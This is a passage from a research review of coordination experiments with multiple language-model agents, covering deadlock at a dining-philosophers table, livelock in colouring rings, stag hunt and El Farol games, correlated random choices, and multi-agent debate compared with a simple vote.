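| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random moves | 30 | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

When all the agents moved at once, agents that moved at random deadlocked less often than any of the models, although their interval overlaps with GPT-5.2's. Fewer deadlocks did not always mean more meals. As a group, random agents ate 0.30 meals per step, more than Gemini (0.15) and Llama (0.27) but less than the other three models (about 0.45 each).

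Taking turns helped because agents could see which forks were already taken. But Claude often deadlocked in this mode too. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trace this to excessive waiting, which produced standoffs that lasted until time ran out, a different failure from a closed circle. The comparison between modes also favours taking turns, because in the first version each agent's turn counts as a step. Thirty steps therefore give each of five agents 6 turns in sequential mode and 30 in simultaneous mode.

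### Messages that arrive a step late

The first version, from February 2026, also let agents send short messages to their neighbours. With simultaneous moves at the five-seat table, GPT-5.2 agents deadlocked in 5 of 20 episodes (25%) without messages and 13 of 20 (65%) with them. The interval for the higher rate is 43–82%. If messages made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 2.5% of the time.

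The other two models hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.5's deadlock rate went from 55% without messages to 60% with them (11 to 12 of 20 episodes), and Grok 4.1's went from 70% to 60% (14 to 12). Across all three models, 30 of 60 episodes ended in deadlock without messages and 37 of 60 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that messages do harm comes from one model, and none of the three gained much from them.

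GPT-5.2's other results add little to the case against messages. At the three-seat table, it deadlocked in 19 of 20 episodes without messages and in all 20 with them, so messages could hardly have made deadlock more frequent. When the agents took turns, messages made no difference at the five-seat table and led to two deadlocks in 20 episodes at the three-seat table. At the five-seat table with simultaneous moves, the group ate 0.45 meals per step with or without messages.

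Timing limited what the messages could do. Agents sent each message together with a move, and their neighbours read it one step later, so any information about that move was already out of date. A message about the next move arrived in time, but its sender had written it before seeing the result of the current move, and often had reason to change its plan.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari report that stated intentions matched actions 29–44% of the time, although their detailed results for GPT-5.2 include one condition at 27%. In the condition where GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rose to 65%, the match rate was 28.9%. Neighbours who relied on these announcements would have been wrong more than half the time.

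### Several rounds before each move

The revised version of the paper removes the delay. All the agents broadcast a message and read everyone else's before anyone moves. With three rounds, they do this three times per step, so a group of five receives 60 messages in total at each step. The next table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash in groups of five, including results for three prompts used without messages.

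| Condition | Episodes deadlocked | Rate and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 27 of 30 | 90% (74–97) |
| One round | 26 of 30 | 86.7% (70–95) |
| Three rounds | 0 of 20 | 0% (0–16) |
| Five rounds | 1 of 20 | 5% (1–24) |
| No messages, ordering rule | 0 of 20 | 0% (0–16) |
| No messages, random waiting | 0 of 20 | 0% (0–16) |
| No messages, predicting neighbours | 1 of 20 | 5% (1–24) |

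One round changed the outcome by a single episode, so getting the messages on time was not enough. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that the agents needed more rounds to agree on different moves. For example, five agents might all announce "right" in the first round, then all offer to switch to "left" in the second, which would deadlock them in the other direction. A third round gives them a chance to notice this and let one agent go first. Five rounds did no better than three, but a difference of one episode in 20 is too small to show whether the extra messages did harm.

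With three rounds, Gemini's agents did what they had announced 76.2% of the time. If each agent kept to its plan independently at that rate, all five would do so in about 26% of steps. The group still avoided deadlock in every episode. One different move is enough to keep the circle open, so the agents did not need to carry out a joint plan exactly.

Gemini's one-round result doesn't contradict GPT-5.2's earlier one, because a group that already deadlocks in 90% of episodes has no room for a rise as large as GPT-5.2's, from 25% to 65%. The revision's results table keeps the no-message results for GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok but omits their one-round results, so GPT-5.2's rise no longer appears there. Hasan and BusiReddyGari didn't run the several-round test on those three models, so it is unknown whether three rounds would reduce GPT-5.2's deadlocks.

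Extra rounds also give the agents more time to think about the table, which could explain some of the improvement. Each agent writes three messages before it moves, and the experiment has no condition in which agents reconsider three times in private. Reading the neighbours' text may still matter most, but the two effects can't be separated in this experiment.

In both versions the agents sent brief statements about their moves but kept their reasoning private, so DPBench provides evidence about sharing plans, not reasoning. If the agents had shared their full reasoning, they might have noticed that they were all following the same rule, or they might have found that rule more convincing.

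Other evidence makes it plausible that Gemini can use messages to single out one agent. *AgentsNet* (2025) tests groups of agents that pass messages along the links of a network. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a perfect 1.00 at agreeing on a common value and at electing a leader, which requires one agent to take a different role from the rest. It scored only 0.39 at colouring the network so that neighbours have different colours. Avoiding deadlock at the dining table is closer to electing a leader than to colouring, because only one agent needs to act differently from the others.

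Some shared resources need agents to act alike rather than differently. In *Port of Mars*, a game that *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) adapts for language models, five players decide how much to spend on maintaining a system they all depend on. The group survived in 81% of games when the players could hold a meeting each round and in 71% when they could not. A message that persuades every player to contribute to maintenance is useful in this game, but at the dining table a message that persuades everyone to act the same way could cause deadlock.

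### Rules that need no messages

Gemini's agents did as well with the right instructions as with three rounds of discussion. The revision's ordering prompt tells agents in even-numbered seats to take the right-hand fork first and those in odd-numbered seats to take the left. This is a variant of numbering the forks. With seats 0 to 4, the first two steps go like this:

1. Seats 0 and 1 reach for the fork between them, and seat 0 gets it because it has the lower number. Seat 2 beats seat 3 to another fork in the same way. Seat 4 takes its right-hand fork unopposed.
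2. Two forks are still free, one beside seat 2 and one beside seat 4. Those two agents take them and eat.

The agents can't all end up waiting for each other in a circle, because an even-numbered agent and an odd-numbered neighbour reach for the same fork first, and whichever misses it holds nothing. Every agent has the same instructions, but they produce different moves because they depend on the seat number. The labels Leader and Follower were not tied to different moves in this way.

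A second prompt asks agents to wait a turn or two at random before picking up a fork. If each agent would normally choose the right-hand fork 90% of the time but now waits half the time, the chance that all five pick up their right-hand forks in one step falls from 59% to 0.45⁵, or about 2%. An agent that waits also leaves its right-hand fork for the neighbour on that side, who may need it to complete a pair.

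Asking agents to predict their neighbours probably worked because the predictions and responses varied, so some agents switched or waited while others went ahead. If five identical agents had all predicted "right" and all chosen left in response, they would have blocked one another just as before. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, found something similar in a guessing game without direct communication. Agents with different personas took on complementary roles when the prompt also told them to think about what the others might do.

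However, thinking about the other agents doesn't reliably help. In a different cooperative game, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents coordinated worse when the prompt told them their partner was an identical copy. Each agent tended to regard its own convention as the natural one, but copies in different roles did not always settle on the same convention. The 5% deadlock rate in DPBench comes from 20 episodes with one model, so it is weak evidence that predicting other agents' actions could replace an explicit rule elsewhere.

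Software can control access to whatever the agents share, so they don't have to resolve conflicts themselves. This matters when several agents edit the same code. Traditional systems make one process wait or start again, but either can waste a lot of an agent's earlier work. *CoAgent* (2026) instead lets agents continue and repairs the specific conflicts, so that the final state is one they could have reached by working one at a time.

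### Group size and memory

Increasing the number of agents at the table from five to ten cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10%, without messages or a new prompt. Deadlock requires every agent to be waiting for the next, which is less likely with more agents, even though larger groups are usually harder to coordinate.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that at each step every agent independently has a probability *q* of falling into line with the others, so that *N* agents close the circle with probability *q*ᴺ. The chance of a deadlock within 30 steps is then

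1 − (1 − *q*ᴺ)³⁰

A *q* of 0.594 gives Gemini's 90% rate with five agents and predicts 15% with ten, close to the 10% that Hasan and BusiReddyGari observed. For GPT-5.2, a *q* of 0.394 gives the 25% rate with five agents and predicts 85% with three, where the actual rate was 95%. The calculation ignores timeouts and treats every step as a fresh start, so it shouldn't be taken as an accurate picture of how the agents behave. But it shows that a small risk repeated at every step can account for most of the difference between group sizes. A single first move can't, because if five agents all lined up 90% of the time, ten would still do so about 81% of the time.

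It also shows that, at a small table, messages could have raised the deadlock rate a lot while making each agent's moves only somewhat more like the others'. GPT-5.2's deadlock rate rises from 25% to 65% with messages, which requires *q* to increase only from 0.39 to 0.51.

Agents at a large table can coordinate poorly even without deadlock. Many may be waiting for a few to finish, and the deadlock rate doesn't measure how long they wait.

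Giving Gemini's agents a memory of earlier steps, without several rounds of messages, made no detectable difference. Agents that remember similar events may draw similar conclusions. The benchmark also gives them little chance to learn from a deadlock, because the first closed circle counts as failure.

### Escaping a loop

Memory can be more useful when agents can retry after each failure. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring and asked each to choose one of two colours that differed from its neighbours' colours. Because each ring had an odd number of agents, the best possible result was one conflict, meaning one pair of neighbours with the same colour.

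If every agent starts with the same colour, each sees a conflict and switches. They all switch at once, so they match again, and the cycle repeats. Computer scientists call this livelock because the agents keep changing colour. Like the deadlock at the dining table, it happens because identical agents respond to identical situations in the same way.

The agents could not send messages. At each step, each agent saw its own and its neighbours' past colours and reread its own private notes on strategy. Parsaee and colleagues ran each setting five times for 15 steps and scored how close the group came to the minimum number of conflicts. A group that never improves on its starting position scores 0%, and one that stays at the minimum throughout scores 100%.

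| Agents | Ring of 3 | Ring of 5 | Ring of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Random colours | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |
| Simple rule that updates 30% of the time | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 escaped the loop. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini stayed stuck, and GPT-4.1 nano almost never got out. In the notes from the o3 runs, agents began by choosing a colour their neighbours weren't using. After seeing the colours flip back and forth, some got out of the loop by waiting a turn before switching. In one ring of five, three agents held their colours while the other two kept changing, and the group reached the minimum of one conflict on the next step.

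Choosing colours at random scored almost as well as o3 on the two smaller rings, so o3's score alone is not strong evidence of a clever strategy. In a ring of three, random choices all match 25% of the time (by the same formula as for the forks) and otherwise leave only one conflict. The simple rule, in which each agent updates with 30% probability, beat o3 on every ring.

o3's clearest advantage was that it usually kept a good arrangement once it reached one. Parsaee and colleagues also measured stability, the share of steps that did not increase the number of conflicts, and o3 scored at least 98.7% on every ring. But GPT-4.1 nano also scored 98.7% in the ring of three, where it was stuck at the maximum number of conflicts and could not add any, so stability is informative only for groups that have already moved out of that state.

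In a few further trials on the ring of three, limited to 20 steps, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all reached the minimum. One of GPT-5.1's agents wrote a rule that if a conflict persisted, the agent with the smallest identification number should switch and the others should stay. Like the seat rule in DPBench, this rule gives identical agents different moves. It works only if the agents adopt compatible rules, which they had to arrive at separately in this experiment.

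Parsaee and colleagues also took the final notes from a successful o3 run, which included advice about waiting and tracking past conflicts, and put them in the starting prompts of o3-mini agents. The o3-mini group had consistently failed on the ring of three, but with the notes it succeeded in two of three trials. Three trials are too few to establish how reliable this is, but the result suggests that written strategies can help agents that would not find them on their own, provided the strategies involve something other than reacting in unison.

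## Experiments with coordination games: matching and spreading out

In simple games with fixed payoffs, researchers can see exactly what agents gain by acting alike or differently. Two of the most widely used are the stag hunt, in which a group does best when everyone makes the same choice, and the El Farol game, in which a group does best when some agents do one thing and the rest do the other.

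### What the games pay

In a stag hunt, each player chooses between hunting a stag with the others and catching a hare alone. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) uses a four-player version. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. A hare is worth 3 points whatever the others do. Anyone who hunts the stag while another player goes after a hare gets nothing.

Hunting the stag therefore pays better on average only if the chance that all three others join is above 30%. If each of them joins independently with probability *p*, that chance is *p*³, so *p* must be above about 67%. This threshold is much higher in larger groups. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) uses a ten-player version in which the stag is worth 20 and a hare 12. There *p*⁹ must exceed 0.6, so each of the other nine players must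 be at least about 94% likely to join.

The El Farol game is named after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. In Ilami and Heydari's version, ten agents decide whether to go to the bar or stay home. An agent receives 1 for staying home, 10 for going if at most six agents go, and −2 for going if seven or more do.

| Agents at the bar | Each agent there gets | Group total |
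|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 |
| 6 | 10 | 64 |
| 7 | −2 | −11 |
| 10 | −2 | −20 |

If the ten agents choose independently and with the same probability, the group can average at most about 42 points, when each agent goes about 43% of the time. The full 64 points require exactly six agents to go, which random choices can't guarantee.

### One word before the hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, let four agents broadcast one word each before a stag hunt. Game theorists would call this cheap talk, because the word was non-binding and did not directly affect payoffs. Some groups contained four different models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Others contained two pairs, each from a single model family.

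| Group | Cooperation without the word | Cooperation with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two same-family pairs | 52.2% | 100% |

GPT-4o and o1-preview also never cooperated without the word and coordinated perfectly with it. The extra step gave the agents another chance to think, but that is unlikely to explain why they went from never cooperating to almost always cooperating.

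A single word can be enough because the agents have little reason to lie. With El Mir and colleagues' payoffs, an agent that plans to catch a hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by tricking them into hunting the stag. If all the others announce "stag", an agent can reasonably estimate the chance that they will hunt it at well above 30%. The agents reasoned step by step before acting, but the others saw only the word, so the experiment shows the value of sharing a very short plan rather than the value of sharing reasoning.

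Signalling cooperation is riskier when other agents can exploit it. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a public goods game, in which agents pay tokens into a pool that is multiplied and shared out, and can then pay to punish one another. With a multiplier of 1.6, cheap talk raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the lower payoff to agents exploiting and punishing those that had signalled cooperation.

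When the pool grew by a factor of 4, cheap talk raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 458 to 480. If the four players share the pool equally, as is usual, a contributor gets back 0.4 of each token in the first version and the whole token in the second. Players in the second version therefore gain nothing by breaking a promise, which makes the game more like a stag hunt.

### False and missing promises

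El Mir and colleagues followed up the one-word experiment by adding dishonest agents. Four agents played five rounds, and in each round they broadcast one word and then chose to hunt stag or hare. In some groups, one or two agents always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare. The table shows how often the other agents hunted stag.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
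| No planted liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One liar | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two liars | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One agent that defects half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

Even without a planted liar, all four agents hunted the stag in only 77% of rounds, so cheap talk was less reliable here than in the original experiment.

With a constant liar in the group, nobody can catch the stag, so the sharp fall after round 1 is a sensible response. The problem is that many agents kept trying. The honest agents averaged 1.5 points per round, half of what they would have earned by always catching hares.

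Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hunting hares for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually went back to hunting the stag at least once. When one agent always lied, the models that switched earned 2.42 points per round and those that persisted earned 0.45. El Mir and colleagues describe these two responses as stable types, but GPT-4o switched for good in all 27 of its trials in groups of four and in only 10 of 27 trials in groups of five and six.

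Missing messages reduced coordination as much as false ones, but only when the agents knew that messages were missing. El Mir and colleagues arranged four agents in a ring, so each could read its two neighbours' words but not the word of the agent opposite. When the agents were told about this restriction in the prompt, all four hunted the stag in 5% of rounds, compared with 70% when they could read every word. When they were not told, all four hunted the stag in every round.

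An agent that trusted both neighbours needed only a 30% chance that the unseen player would join to make hunting the stag worthwhile. Yet agents that knew about the restriction hunted the stag only 35% of the time. They may also have doubted their neighbours, because each neighbour had an unseen player of its own.

El Mir and colleagues conclude that the agents' awareness of hidden messages caused the collapse, not the loss of information. But the prompts that hid the restriction also left out the number of players, so agents may have thought they had heard from everyone. Leaving out the number may also have helped in itself, since groups that could read every word also cooperated every time with these shorter prompts.

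### Copies that cannot talk

Copies of a model can sometimes choose the same option without exchanging messages, because they tend to think of the same one. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in about 53,000 games with 13 models. The agents played each game once, without messages or history, and each knew that the others were running the same model.

The study compares each result with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If *a* is the pair's combined payoff, *N* the combined payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, *O* the best possible combined payoff and *W* the worst, the score is

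(*a* − *N*) / (*O* − *N*) if *a* is at least *N*, and (*a* − *N*) / (*N* − *W*) otherwise

A score of 1 is therefore the best possible outcome, 0 equals the equilibrium result and −1 is the worst outcome. For example, suppose two agents each get 1 point if they press different buttons and nothing if they press the same one. In the symmetric equilibrium they choose at random and earn 1 point between them on average. If each instead presses the left button 85% of the time, they press different buttons in only about 26% of games (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). They then earn an average of 0.51 points between them, which gives a score of −0.49.

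Several open-weight models did about this badly or worse in anti-coordination games, where they had to choose differently from each other. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored below −0.5 in these games but above 0 when they had to match. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

Agents that choose independently with the same probabilities can match every time by always picking the same option. When they have to differ, the limit that Yuan and colleagues proved caps their success rate at 50% for two agents with two options.

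The two hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination, averaged over games with two to ten actions. A score that high suggests the copies found some way to tell their positions apart. Sinishaw and colleagues say the agents had no player number to break the tie, but the experiment queries them as Player 1 and Player 2, each with a payoff table. If the prompts showed which player an agent was, the copies could have used a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option".

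Matching was also much harder in larger groups. With four to six agents in two teams and two actions to choose from, the highest matching score was 0.13, and eight of the eleven open-weight models scored below 0. Adding a third action lowered the score of Gemma 4 e4B, one of the two top-scoring models, from 0.13 to −0.12. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test the hosted models in teams because of the cost.

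Different models can match without messages if the same option, which game theorists call a focal point, stands out to all of them. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, where any answer was good as long as others chose it too. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models often preferred centrally placed options, whereas people drew on shared culture. When prompted to choose the most culturally relevant option, the models did as well as people or better on both sets.

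### Watching what others did

Agents that can't send messages may still learn from one another's past actions. Ilami and Heydari varied who could observe whom among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. They ran 1,080 episodes of 20 rounds each across six games. If agent A had a link to agent B, A could see B's choices from earlier rounds but nothing else. Each agent wrote a one-sentence rationale with its choice, but no other agent read it.

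Ilami and Heydari describe the effect of these links, which they call behavioural coupling, with the equation

**a**(*t* + 1) = *ηθ***1** + [(1 − *η* − *κ*)*I* + *κM*] **a**(*t*)

Here **a**(*t*) lists every agent's action in round *t*, written as a number, and *θ* is the target towards which the game's feedback pulls the agents. The strength of that pull is *η*, and *κ* is the strength of imitation. The matrix *M* averages the actions that each agent can observe, *I* leaves each agent's own action unchanged, and **1** is a column of ones that gives every agent the same target. For a single agent, the equation means

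next action = *η* × target + (1 − *η* − *κ*) × own last action + *κ* × average last action of observed peers

Suppose an agent last chose 10, the target is 20 and its peers averaged 30. With *η* = 0.1 and *κ* = 0.5, it next chooses 2 + 4 + 15 = 21. With no imitation, it would choose 2 + 9 = 11. The equation is DeGroot averaging with an added pull towards a target. Ilami and Heydari offer it as a simplified picture of the agents, not an exact model.

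The next table compares groups with no links and groups in which everyone observed everyone. Welfare is the group's total payoff, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. The correlation shows how welfare changed as the number of links rose from 0 to 90.

| Game | Welfare, no links | Welfare, all links | Correlation with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying an unknown option | 1,823 | 2,031 | +0.89 |
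| Guesses that must add up to a hidden number | −8,640 | −5,665 | +0.35 |
| Stag hunt | 2,082 | 2,408 | +0.06 |
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | −0.60 |
| Public goods with a threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | −0.24 |
| El Farol | 192 | 125 | −0.54 |

In the first three games, the choices that attract each agent are broadly good for the group, and observation helped or made no clear difference. In the other three, an agent can gain at the group's expense by free-riding or by adding to a crowd, and observation tended to lower welfare. The correlation is statistically significant in every game except the stag hunt.

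The public goods game shows how large the harm can be. Each token an agent contributes returns 5 tokens to the group but only half a token to that agent. The payoffs imply that agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens per round without links and about 6 with all the links. Their choices moved towards those of the peers they observed, so low contributions spread.

Imitation explains the El Farol result less well. Agents in that game moved slightly away from what the peers they observed had done, which would require a negative *κ* in the equation. Avoidance can still synchronize a group, as it did when the agents in LoopBench all switched colours at once. Even without links, the El Farol agents learned the total attendance after every round, so they already had a common signal to react to.

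They also played El Farol badly in every condition. After adjusting for discounting, the group earned about 15 points per round with no links and about 10 with all links present. It could have earned about 42 if each agent had chosen independently at random, and it would have earned 10 if everyone had stayed home.

The arrangement of links mattered too. Among networks with 40 links, two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge had the lowest welfare in all three games with conflicting incentives, 13–33% below the best arrangement. Ilami and Heydari suggest that bad habits became entrenched within each cluster, although the clustered network also differed from the others in several other ways.

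The clean split between the two sets of games rests on little evidence. With three games on each side, a random ordering would separate them this cleanly one time in 20. Only one game required agents to spread out, and all the agents were copies of one small model. Ilami and Heydari also used pilot runs to choose game settings in which information could make a difference.

### Random choices that coincide

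Agents that think about El Farol can do worse than agents that choose at random, which do fairly well. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* tested three or four agents competing for one or two places without messages. An agent got 1 point for going when there was room or for staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. Larger models exceeded the capacity in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent went at random, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, they would exceed it 26% of the time with three agents and one place, and 31% with four agents and two places.

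That baseline is stricter than the one implied by the payoffs. The agents were instructed to maximize their own points, and agents choosing independently at the equilibrium for those payoffs would exceed the capacity in 50% and 57% of rounds in the same two set-ups. The smaller models' rate is therefore close to what self-interested random choice would produce, while the larger models' rate is clearly higher. The comparison between model sizes did not control for every other difference between the runs.

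Reasoning can synchronize agents through irrelevant details in their prompts. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to participate in a task. The group's loss was (*f* − *q*)², where *f* was the fraction that participated and *q* was one third. If each agent participates independently one third of the time, the average loss is (1/3 × 2/3)/4, or about 0.056.

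GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often used an identifier in the prompt, a long string of digits and letters, as a source of randomness. They tended to participate if its numerical value fell in the lowest third of the possible range. GPT-6 Sol didn't follow this rule with its reasoning turned off. The rule works well if every agent has its own random identifier, but agents that share one will make the same choice.

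| Identifier | Loss, GPT-6 Sol | Loss, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A different random one for each agent | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| One shared by the group | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Different ones created in the same millisecond | 0.385 | 0.368 |

With a shared identifier, all four agents made the same choice in about nine groups out of ten. Each agent still participated about a third of the time, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem. At that participation rate, the expected loss is (1 + 3*r*)/18, where *r* is the correlation between two agents' choices. The observed losses imply correlations of about 0.9 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.8 for Gemini. The identifiers in the last row all differed but began with the same timestamp, which put them all in the lowest third. More than 90% of agents participated.

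Reasoning also helped less when the agents shared a subject line. In an earlier test with GPT-6 Sol and no identifiers, each prompt included an irrelevant subject line about coloured stationery. Reasoning reduced the group's loss by 0.029 more when the agents had different subject lines than when they shared one (98.3% interval 0.016–0.043). This difference is about half the loss from independent random choices.

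Thinking about being a copy did not solve the problem either. Without an identifier, Gemini never participated. According to summaries of its reasoning, it often argued that identical agents would make identical choices, so it was better for all to stay out (a loss of 0.111) than for all to participate (a loss of 0.444). But the agents could have halved the loss from staying out by choosing at random.

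Instructing the models to choose independently at random reduced the increase in loss from sharing an identifier, but only from 0.17 in both models to 0.12 in GPT-6 Sol and 0.06 in Gemini. Giving each agent a private random number worked much better, because the models participated whenever their number was below one third. Combining different models in a group might not help if they share an identifier, since GPT-6 Sol and the Gemini models made the same choice for more than 90% of identifiers. Ezaki and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

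### Thinking harder about a partner

Long reasoning may also lead an agent to adopt a convention that its partner doesn't share. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* studies this with a two-player game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can turn on a light that Bob sees, leave it off, or remove the wall for a 5-point penalty. Bob then guesses the animal, and the pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Either player can also end the game for a point or less.

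Removing the wall guarantees 5 points. Using the light doesn't deduct any points, but the players have not agreed on what it means. If they interpret it the same way with probability *c*, signalling earns 10*c* − 10(1 − *c*) = 20*c* − 10 points on average. This is more than 5 only if *c* is above 75%.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason for "on" to mean cat rather than dog, but chose cat anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Reading one line of each other's reasoning before the game would have exposed the disagreement.

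More reasoning made this mistake more common in smaller models. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 points with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort. Grok 4.1 Fast went from 1.20 to 0.41, a difference well within the margin of error. The assumption of a shared convention appeared more often in both models' reasoning traces as effort increased. In some newer models, more reasoning made the mistake less common. The next table shows how often these models removed the wall when playing Alice.

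| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Aharon and colleagues also found no clear benefit from more reasoning when the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b tried to match other agents' answers. It often wrote longer explanations and then chose the first option on the list. The list was in random order, so choosing the first option did not reliably lead agents to the same answer.

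A general instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the cat-and-dog game safer, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 5 points at every level of effort. But in a ten-round version, where a pair can learn what a signal means and keep using it, the same instruction lowered Grok's average from 95.8 points to 50, because the agents played safe in every round. Conventions are therefore risky only when the agents have no way to establish them.

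### Messages that assign different roles

Most of the evidence on spreading out comes from agents that share a way of thinking, a past or an input, and none of the El Farol experiments let agents send messages. It is therefore too broad to conclude from these results that communication helps agents match and hurts them when they need to spread out.

When agents can send messages in Ilami and Heydari's version of El Farol, one of them could broadcast "agents 1 to 6 go, agents 7 to 10 stay home". If everyone followed this plan, the group would earn the full 64 points, and no agent would gain by breaking it alone. An agent told to stay home would be the seventh at the bar if it went, and would get −2 instead of 1. An agent told to go would lose 9 points by staying home. The group could share the benefits by taking turns at the bar.

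Assigned roles would also help in Ezaki and colleagues' task. If exactly one of the four agents participated, the loss would be (1/4 − 1/3)², or 0.007, about an eighth of the loss from independent random choices.

The best evidence that messages can help agents take different actions comes from the dining table, where Gemini agents stopped deadlocking once they had several rounds of messages before each move. Yuan and colleagues provide related evidence from agents that did not exchange messages. Two agents had to collect targets that only one of them could take, targets that both had to take together, or a mixture. Labels such as Leader and Follower had not been enough to make the agents act differently. A new prompt asked each agent to work out what each target required and how the whole team should divide the work, then take the part that went with its label.

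This raised the success rate to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that had the same information but tried to predict each other's actions. Those predictions were more than 90% accurate when the agents had to choose the same target, but only about 30% accurate when they had to choose different ones.

Spreading out can therefore be a matching task in which the agents have to agree on one plan that gives them different actions. Copies that think alike may find this easier because they are likely to propose the same plan. The plan must assign each agent an action. If ten copies all read "some of us should stay home", they may all stay home or all leave it to someone else. If their plans differ, they also need a rule for choosing between them, such as following the lowest-numbered agent's proposal.

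## Experiments with debate: discussion compared with a vote

Questions with a correct answer test discussion harder than games do, because agents can all agree on a wrong answer. Most experiments of this kind use multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues introduced in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Agents usually answer alone first, then read one another's responses and revise their own over several rounds. The most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

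The agents share both answers and rationales. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) uses a version that prompts each agent to treat the others' reasoning "as additional advice". If the responses are too long, the model summarizes them first.

Du and colleagues reported that debate improved factual accuracy and reasoning, and many variants followed. But debate ends in a vote, so a group could beat a single agent either because its members discussed the question or simply because they produced several answers to vote on.

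### Debate against a plain vote

Choi and colleagues' theorem predicts that discussion does not make the average agent more accurate. To separate the effect of discussion from that of voting, they also took a vote on the agents' first answers. The table shows the accuracy of five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, which all read one another's responses for two rounds.

| Test | One agent | Vote, no debate | Debate |
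|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| School maths problems | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Completing everyday descriptions | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Judging chatbot replies | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% |
| Average | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% |

The vote averaged about three points higher than debate, although it used 5 responses per question and debate used 15. All of that lead came from arithmetic. Excluding arithmetic, debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%.

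Voting works well for arithmetic because copies of a model that make mistakes tend to get different wrong numbers. If five independent copies were each right 81.4% of the time, a majority would be right about 95% of the time, and the most common answer would be right even more often because the errors are scattered. After the debate, the group did worse than one copy alone, which suggests that the copies had adopted one another's mistakes.

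The vote had a broader lead with Llama 3.1-8B. It averaged 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for the best of nine debate settings, and still led that setting by more than two points when arithmetic was excluded. Longer debates lowered Qwen's average, from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Its average also fell to 67% or less, below that of a single agent, when all responses went through a central agent that then wrote the next answer.

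In other tests, debate did slightly better than a vote. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a debate among three agents with a vote on five separate answers, using seven text benchmarks and five models. Debate's average was 0.5 to 1.3 points higher for four of the models and 0.2 points lower for the fifth.

The average hides how much the results depended on the subject. Debate beat the vote for all five models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by up to 3.8 points, but the vote beat debate for all five on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, by up to 5.2 points.

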